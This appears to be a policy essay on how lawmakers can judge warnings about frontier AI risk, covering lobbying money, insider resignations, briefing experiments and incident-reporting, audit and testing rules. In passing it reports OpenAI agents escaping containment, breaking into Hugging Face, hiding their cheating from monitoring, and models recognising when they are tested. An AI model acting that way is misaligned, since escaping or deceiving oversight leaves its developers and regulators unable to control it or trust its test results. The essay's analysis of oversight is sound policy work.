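These companies lobby on many subjects, so only part of the money concerns AI safety. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the government watchdog group POGO. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million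 from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026).

Election spending is larger than lobbying spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. Some of it went to groups that don't disclose their donors, and some to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to the super PAC Public First Action, about 20 times what it spent on lobbying in the second quarter.

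Anthropic is pressing Congress for new "guardrails", so its $40 million is hard to reconcile with Brendan Steinhauser's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action. In a race between two New York Democrats, groups affiliated with Anthropic backed Alex Bores, who lost, while Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked him. Lawmakers can infer that the two companies expect to benefit from different laws, but they can't tell from the spending whether Anthropic is motivated by concern about AI or by competition with OpenAI.

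Lawmakers can learn a little more from the companies' stated positions. In September, OpenAI was pushing for national rules that would depend on a model's capabilities and include testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, Business Standard reported. A draft from Senate negotiators would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI supported the Senate Commerce Committee talks, while Anthropic and other critics feared the talks would let the industry police itself. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years, which a safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of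 state laws*, 2026).

A company that supports "mandatory rules" doesn't necessarily want stricter law. If the federal bill would replace tougher state laws, a company that wants mild rules has reason to support it. The campaign groups that signed ARI's letter saw this risk and asked senators to let states set stricter rules than Congress and to make independent audits compulsory. To tell whether a company wants stricter law, lawmakers need to compare the bill it supports with the law it would otherwise face.

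The companies do differ by that measure. Massachusetts legislators have proposed making large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, and Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the idea, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Yet Anthropic's draft for Congress was milder than safety advocates wanted. These positions suggest that Anthropic wants stricter law than OpenAI does and milder law than the campaigners do. But a senator still can't tell from them whether Anthropic wants stricter or milder law than the senator would choose with full information.

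This uncertainty should affect how lawmakers respond to an alarm. The company in the earlier example wants a law 0.2 milder than lawmakers do. If lawmakers know this, an alarm means that severity is above 0.9, and they set the law at 0.95. If there is a one in three chance that the company is a different kind that sounds the alarm whatever the truth is, to impress investors or burden rivals, they should set the law at only 0.63 after an alarm. Because an alarm now leads to a milder law, a company that dislikes strict law will raise one whenever severity is above 0.69. Reassurance therefore becomes more informative, and the law after it falls from 0.45 to 0.34.

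Overall, lawmakers' expected loss rises only slightly, from 0.061 to 0.063. They do much worse if they are sure of the company's leaning and wrong. If they still treat every alarm as a reluctant admission, their expected loss is 0.136, well above the 0.083 they would have if they listened to nobody.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Individuals can send costly signals too. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Jacob Coxon, whose warning on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 alarmed Congress, quit two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He also said he was leaving the industry.

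This is good evidence that Coxon meant it. Someone who wanted only attention could have waited two months and had both the shares and the audience. It isn't perfect evidence, because attention has value too, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he gains if talk of danger raises the value of AI companies and probably loses if it brings strict regulation.

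Sincerity doesn't make a forecast right, because someone who is sincerely mistaken would make the same sacrifice. Suppose a researcher in Coxon's position would have a 60% chance of holding his view if catastrophe were coming and a 30% chance if it weren't. Learning that he sincerely holds it should double the odds of catastrophe. A lawmaker who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 18%, which is a serious change but far from certainty.

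A resignation is weak evidence of danger if lawmakers hear only from the most alarmed people in a large workforce. If 3,000 researchers each had an independent one in a thousand chance of resigning in alarm even when all was well, the chance that at least one would resign would be about 95%. Lawmakers would learn more from the share of researchers who agree with Coxon than from one resignation. Some colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years", Solender reported.

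Coxon's resignation isn't evidence of misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His most useful statement for lawmakers may have been one that drew less attention, that AI models know when someone is testing them and that this was "just a daily fact" of the work. Lawmakers could ask other developers and outside testers whether that is true, because the answer affects any law that relies on tests.

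Evan Hubinger took a different kind of risk by speaking up without resigning from Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

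It is hard to judge how much Hubinger risked with his post. Most employers would punish a manager for one like it, especially before a share sale. But Anthropic has always presented itself as the developer that takes danger seriously, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo. If Hubinger expected that reaction, he risked little, and lawmakers should give the post less weight as a signal. Amodei also risked little by agreeing, since the company went on building AI.

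Hubinger's two statements also deserve different treatment. The 10% figure is a forecast that depends on how quickly AI improves and how well safety research keeps up, since Hubinger judged the risk from current systems to be low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). The admission that Anthropic has no plan is about the present, and Hubinger runs the research that would produce one. The admission is also poor marketing, because a company might like investors to hear that its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, but would hardly want them to hear that it doesn't know how to control it. A committee could follow up by asking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for whatever plans they do have.

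Lawmakers shouldn't count Coxon, Hubinger and Marks as three independent witnesses. They all worked at Anthropic and had read much of the same research. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more safety-minded company, so people who already feared AI had more reason than most to apply there. Some employees may have been just as alarmed before they saw any unreleased models. A lawmaker who meets one of them should ask what they believed when they were hired, and what they have seen since that changed their mind.

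## Do briefings change what lawmakers believe and do?

A warning like Jacob Coxon's can draw a lawmaker's attention to the subject, change what they believe about it, change their position on a bill, or make their beliefs more accurate. It is hard to show that a briefing caused any of these changes, because lawmakers who ask for briefings usually care about the subject already. Several researchers have avoided this problem by choosing at random which lawmakers receive information. Most measured positions, which are public, and none directly measured whether lawmakers' beliefs became more accurate.

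### One-page reports for 76 legislators

In 2015 the political scientist Adam Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, an informal group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, in the lower house of an unnamed southern state. As Zelizer (2018) reports in *Legislating while Learning*, he wrote one-page reports on 16 bills meant to help veterans. He arranged meetings with 76 of the chamber's 99 members and briefed each on four of the bills, picked at random. One bill concerned students training as military officers, whose extra courses used up their state scholarships before they graduated. Its report explained the current law, the proposed change and the cost of more than $200,000 a year.

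Zelizer then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had discussed with them and 8.1% of the others. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, in an interview that this is about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. The true gain could be from about 1 to 10 percentage points.

Zelizer concludes that members learned something from the briefings that they had not picked up from the debate. The gain was about the same for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as for those that did not (5.2). If the briefings had only told members that the bills existed, the gain should have been smaller for bills that reached the floor, because members would have heard of those anyway.

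The briefings mainly influenced legislators who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on those who rarely did. This pattern fits the theory that advice works best between people who want similar things, although Zelizer cautions that friendship may explain it as well as ideology. The pattern also means that better information can widen disagreement by helping legislators act on their existing leanings.

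Briefings can raise support for bills without improving legislators' judgement. Suppose half of all bills are good, half are bad, and briefings raise support for both kinds by five points. Legislators would back more of each and be no better at telling them apart. To show that briefings improve accuracy, an experiment would need to include bills that members should support less once they understand them.

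### A bill with a mistake in it

Zelizer's experiment included one such bill. Its sponsor had made a drafting error serious enough to draw opposition from powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer's briefings were critical of the bill. Of the 55 legislators in the experiment he had not briefed on it, 43 cosponsored the bill and 51 voted for it. Of the 21 he had briefed, 13 cosponsored it and 16 voted for it.

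Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing accuracy. Members who learned of a real flaw became less supportive, which looks encouraging, but the sponsor corrected the error after the briefings and before asking for cosponsors on the floor. The briefed legislators were therefore more reluctant than their colleagues to support a version that no longer contained the mistake. They may have had other doubts, or they may have been acting on outdated information.

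Zelizer warns against reading much into one bill that he picked out afterward, and the numbers are small. Still, the same thing could easily happen with frontier AI. A member who was briefed in early June 2026 on how AI companies contain their models would have needed a second briefing in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped.

### How a briefing spreads

Most members don't attend a given briefing, so its effect on a vote depends partly on what attendees tell the others. In the state Zelizer studied, most legislators shared a suite with one or two colleagues. Their assistants sat together in a common room, where Zelizer also had a desk and could hear how freely they shared information.

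In 2016 he repeated the experiment with 81 legislators and 16 bills, this time never briefing two officemates on the same bill. He then combined the data from both years to see whether briefing one legislator changed what their officemate did. The table shows the gain in cosponsorship, in percentage points, compared with cases where he briefed neither.

| Whom Zelizer briefed | All bills | Bills that failed in committee | Bills that reached the floor |
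|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| An officemate only | 3.5 | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| Both | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 |

Briefing legislators also changed the positions of their officemates. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, puts the effect on officemates at 80% of the effect on the briefed legislators, but in the Niskanen Center interview he put it at about 60%. The effect on officemates appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators look to a colleague when they have to vote. Zelizer briefed members between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session of about 14 weeks. Briefed members' support began to rise around week 8 or 9 and their officemates' around week 10 or 12, which is consistent with the officemates watching and copying them.

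A legislator who copies a colleague's position also copies any mistake in it. Legislators in the experiment shared offices only with members of their own party, so information that spread between officemates stayed within one party.

Repetition also swayed legislators. When Zelizer briefed both officemates, support rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Discussing the briefing may have helped them understand it, but both had received the same report from the same person, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the report was right.

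Work on Congress suggests that colleagues' expertise can also move votes. Christian Fong of the University of Michigan studied members who joined a committee partway through a term, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. He told the Niskanen Center that colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. They already voted together 73% of the time, which left limited room for change. The seats were not assigned at random, but the members who took them resembled those appointed at the usual time, and little else changes in the middle of a term.

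The state Zelizer studied also lost a source of expertise when its legislature abolished the joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganization. In the next two-year assembly, the median House member cosponsored 4.7% of veterans' bills, down from 12.5%, and the median senator's share fell from 15.9% to 10.5%. Zelizer found no similar fall for other subjects. He thinks members had relied on the committee for information, but committees also promote their subjects, so members may have cosponsored less because they lost that encouragement.

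### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

The 2016 experiment included a second messenger, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and knew many of the legislators. He used the same material as the caucus staffer and also met members face to face. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report in *The Limits of Lobbying* that the staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points, after adjusting for the chance assignment of some popular bills to the staffer. The veteran met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators and had no detectable effect.

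The result is consistent with lawmakers discounting advice from people with a stake in the outcome. However, only one person filled each role, so the two people, rather than their jobs, may explain the difference.

Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a northeastern state with a professional, well-staffed legislature. In each experiment, lobbyists for colleges sent one-page research reports to randomly chosen legislators from a pool of about 200 and asked them to tweet support for student aid or building grants. The reports made no measurable difference. In the last experiment, no legislators tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had contacted them. Tweets are a weak measure of what legislators think, and Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when members are drafting a bill.

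If these results carry over to frontier AI, the same facts would persuade more members when they come from Congress's own nonpartisan staff than when they come from Anthropic or a campaign group. But AI companies hold much of the best information, and Congress no longer has its Office of Technology Assessment. The experiments tested written summaries and short conversations. A live demonstration, like the one in which Anthropic's model robbed a simulated bank, may be far more persuasive, whether or not it is more informative.

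### Discussion in a caucus

Zelizer also tested whether discussion among legislators changes their positions. Members of a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators each proposed several of their own bills, and he picked one per member at random for discussion. Members learned which bill they would present only after the meeting had begun, so the choice could not affect who came. Sponsors described what their bills would do and cost, and colleagues asked questions.

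In the first year, nine members attended and presented bills. Discussion raised cosponsorship among members of the other party by 4.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.9%, and had no effect on members of the sponsor's own party. Zelizer took this as a sign that legislators are especially uncertain about the other party's bills and so have more to learn from the sponsor.

The published version of the study added a second year of data, and the difference between the parties largely disappeared. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, reanalyzed the results for 137 legislators. Cosponsorship rose by 2 points overall, which was not statistically significant, and by 4.9 points among those who attended. The estimates held up under other methods of calculation. Discussed bills were no more likely to pass or to attract amendments, but the experiments included too few bills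 to detect a moderate effect.

Legislators may also support a colleague's bill without learning much about it. *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, a summary of the published study, lists reputation and reciprocity as central reasons that discussion increased support. A member who cosponsors a bill because the sponsor is likable or may return the favor has not necessarily changed their beliefs about the issue.

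Lawmakers in one legislature reversed their position on a booster seat bill after learning something new about their voters but nothing new about car seats. A Democratic sponsor told the caucus about the bill, which would have required booster seats for children up to age 12, and a Republican who attended signed on. The Senate passed it unanimously, and two thirds of the House supported it. Before the governor could sign it, conservative activists attacked it as government interference in parenting. The legislature took the bill back, and two thirds of the House then opposed it.

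Polling results can also change how legislators vote. In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators voted much more in line with local opinion than the others did. Legislators can learn what voters want from an accurate poll, but not whether the voters are right about a technical question.

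### Matching researchers with congressional offices

The experiments described so far took place in state legislatures, whose members have far fewer staff than members of Congress. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe a trial they ran on child and family policy with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers during the 2019–20 Congress.

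The program's staff first asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. They then trained researchers with the right expertise and arranged for them to meet with the office. The researchers could write fact sheets, give briefings, testify or comment on bill text, but could not lobby. Crowley and colleagues randomly chose which offices and which researchers joined the program. Offices in the comparison group received publicly available research material.

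About six months later, staff in the participating offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than staff in the other offices, but not more valuable for designing policy directly or for defending positions they already held. Crowley and colleagues also found that, over six months, participating offices were 23.3% more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children or families that contained research language, meaning references to studies, statistics or the need for research. The two groups were equally likely to introduce bills on the subject, so the program seems to have changed how offices wrote bills and not what they worked on.

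This is the best evidence that a lasting relationship with experts, rather than a single meeting, can change what happens in Congress. It measures what staff say they value and what offices write, not accuracy. A bill that orders a new study counts as using research, and so would one that cites a weak paper and ignores ten better ones. The researchers also had no commercial stake in policy on children comparable to AI companies' stake in AI law.

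### The parties cite different research

If members of both parties drew on the same evidence, briefing either party would help build a common understanding. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang tested whether they do by tracing which scientific papers appear in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and in 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

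Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science under Democratic control as under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, it cited on average 196 more papers over the next two years. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. Hearing documents include witnesses' written statements, so part of the difference in Congress may come from which witnesses the chairs invite.

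The parties also cited different papers. About 5% to 6% of the papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with the 12% to 13% that Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. The gap remained when they compared documents with almost identical titles. For example, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute published papers on the minimum wage that cited 62 studies between them, and only one study appeared in both. The Urban Institute cited research on who gains from a higher minimum wage, while the Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely on jobs.

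Both sets of studies may be sound, but a legislator who reads only one of the two papers may know half of the problem well and be hardly aware of the other half.

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge and 44% trusted them completely, compared with 64% and 10% of Republicans. Republicans may use other kinds of evidence, although a preliminary check of hearing witnesses did not show them relying more on people from outside universities and research. People may also cite research to support decisions they have already made, so Democrats' greater use of science does not prove that they understand an issue better.

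In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that the few papers both parties cite tend to be older, more influential among scientists and less likely to be preprints (papers released before peer review). In computer science, the overlap between the papers the two parties cited was 20% to 25% of the level expected by chance, among the lowest of any field.

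That is a poor starting point for evidence on frontier AI, much of which appears as preprints or company reports and may be out of date within a year. But the congressional documents end with the 2019–20 Congress, before catastrophic AI risk was a major subject there. In 2026 Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders both pressed for strict AI law, so party may matter less on this subject than on the minimum wage.

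### Briefings on AI risk

The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one of the few experiments on how lawmakers respond to information about AI. With The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 state legislators. Some received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a comparison group received only basic material about the organization. The researchers measured engagement, such as clicks on links. Stories drew as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than the comparison message.

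Clicking a link shows that a legislator paid attention, but they can pay attention to a vivid story without learning how typical it is. An anecdote could therefore get AI onto a legislator's agenda as easily as a careful summary of the evidence could.

Campaign groups usually judge their briefings by counting commitments. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has been briefing members of the British Parliament on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This is ControlAI's own measure of success, and there is no comparison group. The two Houses have roughly 1,400 members, so if even one in ten already supported such rules, ControlAI could have found 100 backers without changing anyone's mind.

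Other politicians can still see from the signatures that supporting such rules is respectable, and some signatories may well have changed their minds. But Zelizer's results suggest that briefings mostly influence people who were already sympathetic, and the experiment with the veterans' advocate suggests a campaigner may influence fewer people than a neutral official would. Neither experiment dealt with a subject as frightening or unfamiliar as human extinction.

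A briefing program on AI could test whether it makes staff's beliefs more accurate with little extra effort. Its organizers could brief a random half of interested offices in one month and the other half in the next, and in between ask staff in both groups the same checkable questions, such as whether METR investigated all the rogue groups of agents at OpenAI or only one incident, and whether outside testers can reliably read a model's reasoning. A good briefing should bring staff closer to the right answers, even when those are less alarming or less reassuring than the briefer would like. Forecasts are harder to grade, but organizers could ask staff for the strongest reason to doubt the forecast they had just heard. Staff who can't give one have probably heard only one side.

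## How can lawmakers check what they are told?

Legislative staff can check a briefing on AI risk only against evidence that the briefer did not choose. That evidence has to exist, and someone outside the AI company has to be able to read it. Lawmakers can demand it themselves, pass laws that make companies produce it, or rely on testers, employees and technical advisers to find it. Most of these methods let someone outside the company see the evidence, but often that person is not a lawmaker.

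### Subpoenas and sworn testimony

A committee can use a subpoena to get the test results, logs and messages behind a company's claim. The majority party controls most subpoenas, and Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what members plan to investigate, and in late November the newest entries were all about Nvidia. Three House committees had scheduled a transcribed interview with Jensen Huang, in which members and staff question a witness at length and keep a full record. Senator Andy Kim wanted Huang and two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee. One of the secretaries, Howard Lutnick of Commerce, had already come off the witness list for that committee's hearing on 3 December.

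Lying to Congress is a crime only in some settings. Federal law punishes lies under oath, and also unsworn lies told to a committee in an official investigation or review. It generally does not punish a lobbyist for misleading a senator in a private meeting.

A witness who fears prosecution can refuse to answer, but a company cannot use that right to withhold its documents. If a company ignores a subpoena, the chamber can ask the Justice Department to prosecute or ask a court to order compliance. Both take time, and prosecution is a weak threat against the executive branch because the Justice Department is part of that branch. When the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt in June 2024, the department declined to prosecute.

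The committee sees whatever the subpoena produces and decides who else can see it. It misses anything that nobody recorded and anything it did not know to ask for. It may also struggle to read everything it receives. At one minute each, the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged would take one person about 146 eight-hour days to read.

### Reports that companies must file

If a law requires reports, lawmakers don't have to guess what to ask for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, requires a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact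 trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could still obtain them.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, to legislators or anyone else, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

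The state legislature will see little of what companies file. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send it a yearly report on incidents, but the information must be anonymized and combined. If the report mentions two incidents, legislators may not learn whether both happened at the same company. The attorney general must send a similar summary of employees' warnings. Officials may forward the original reports to the legislature after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security, but they don't have to. The public cannot get the original reports through a records request.

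Legislators will see even less about models that companies use internally before release. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The yearly report does not have to cover them, and the act does not expressly let officials forward them to the legislature.

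The definition of an incident also leaves gaps. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The agents did try to hide their cheating, but such deception counts only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI missed signs of this one for weeks.

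The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines incidents more broadly, so losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The table compares where the reports go under four sets of rules.

| | Who receives incident reports | What the legislature gets | Largest penalty for not reporting |
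|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymized summary; originals if officials choose | $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A new under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general who ask | Emergency orders, reports on their use, and a yearly report on the auditors | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
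| White House accord and task force | The administration | Nothing on a fixed schedule | None |

The daily penalty would make the FRONTIER Act much more expensive to break than SB 53. A company that hid an incident for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. But a state attorney general would routinely receive more evidence than a member of Congress. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress would get each order restricting a dangerous model and two reports a year on how that power is used, while incident reports would go to the under secretary and to state attorneys general who signed up for them. Companies' safety assessments would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Existing law does not let agencies use such exemptions to keep records from Congress, but in practice this mainly helps committees,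 because agencies usually treat a request from an individual member like one from the public.

Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor of the bill, said in a release from Rep. Trahan's office that the July breakout was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, such an incident could still be kept from most of Congress unless the regulator or a committee chose to publish the report.

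Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The changes concern evaluators' access to companies and reports of near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If a model tried to escape its test environment and the barriers held, the company would not have lost control, so it might have nothing to report under the bill's July text, though lawmakers could learn a lot about the next model from the attempt. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of such warnings from pilots and others since 1976. Regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, which encourages reporting. AI companies would need a similar incentive, because outsiders rarely hear of a near miss that a company doesn't disclose.

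### Outside testers and auditors

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without a company's help. According to Stan, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for two months and left messages on other people's websites, which helped outside researchers trace what they had done. Outsiders would have had little evidence if the agents had plotted only on OpenAI's own machines.

Lawmakers depend on the company's permission to check everything else. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI let METR investigate only one incident. Lawmakers can read METR's findings on that incident but cannot tell from them what happened in the others.

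A permanent investigator could insist on more information. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal for one. An earlier federal board, which began reviewing cyberattacks in 2022, could not issue subpoenas. It still concluded in 2024 that avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed a Chinese group to steal officials' emails. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so a new board would be safer if Congress established it and its powers in law.

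Most current proposals rely on auditors, who check companies regularly whether or not anything has gone wrong. Of the three states with frontier AI laws (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The White House accord also gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors, and sets January deadlines for control standards and reviews by their boards, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. None of the deadlines is for giving the auditors' findings to Congress, so lawmakers may learn in January that every company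 has an auditor without learning what any auditor found.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. An auditor can usually determine compliance from records, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. To prevent that, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

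The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Its main task would be to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could not settle that question from records, and four of the leading companies have admitted that they cannot quantify the worst case. Lawmakers should treat its verdict as an expert's opinion, though one informed by the evidence.

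An auditor's findings can depend on who pays for the audit. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

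The July FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose the verifier that audits it, though neither could have a financial interest in the other. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended a fix. That penalty would encourage caution, although verifiers would still be under pressure to be lenient to keep their clients. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report to two committees each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. The committees could use this report to judge how far to trust the verifiers' verdicts, but they would not see the evidence behind those verdicts.

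### Testing by the government

Government testers have no client to please, and some can work with classified information. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 plan would use both government and private testers. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might require national security experts. Private testers might be better suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators and escape from test environments.

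A rule on testing also has to define which models it covers. The FRONTIER Act goes by the amount of computing used in training, which a company knows in advance. A Senate bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would cover any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. This definition is closer to what lawmakers care about, but a company might not know whether its model was covered until someone had tested it.

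Lawmakers do not automatically receive the results of government tests. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported that the administration would not disclose information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A lawmaker who hears that officials have examined a model therefore cannot tell what they looked for, how long they had or what result would have stopped the release. The administration asks companies for more evidence than it gives Congress. In October its task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

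Congress can respond by subpoenaing the framework, making funding depend on its release, or passing a law that requires the testers to report to named committees. It can also hear from the testers directly. Federal employees have had a legal right to give information to Congress since 1912, although secrecy rules limit what they may reveal and to whom. If an agency pressures its staff to report informally, as former officials said happened at CAISI, Congress has fewer written results to request.

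The testers also need money and people. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, according to the commentary *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July bill dropped both and gave the work to the new under secretary without mentioning CAISI.

In the European Union, independent scientists can prompt government testing of AI models. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission appoints a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, none of whom may be tied to an AI developer. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. It can also ask the Commission to demand documents the panel needs. The Commission can then evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to help and require access to the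 model, including its source code. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The panel advises the Commission and national regulators. It does not report to the European Parliament, whose members would have to question the Commission to learn of an alert. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A breakout during a company's internal tests could fall within that exemption, even though it might be the earliest sign of danger.

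### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a test that the developer never reported. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish certain employees for warning that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, even if it has broken no law. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously.

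The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take such warnings to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include the state legislature, journalists or outside evaluators, and the act does not define "federal authority", so an employee cannot be sure that it covers a member of Congress. An older California law protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing, but only about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

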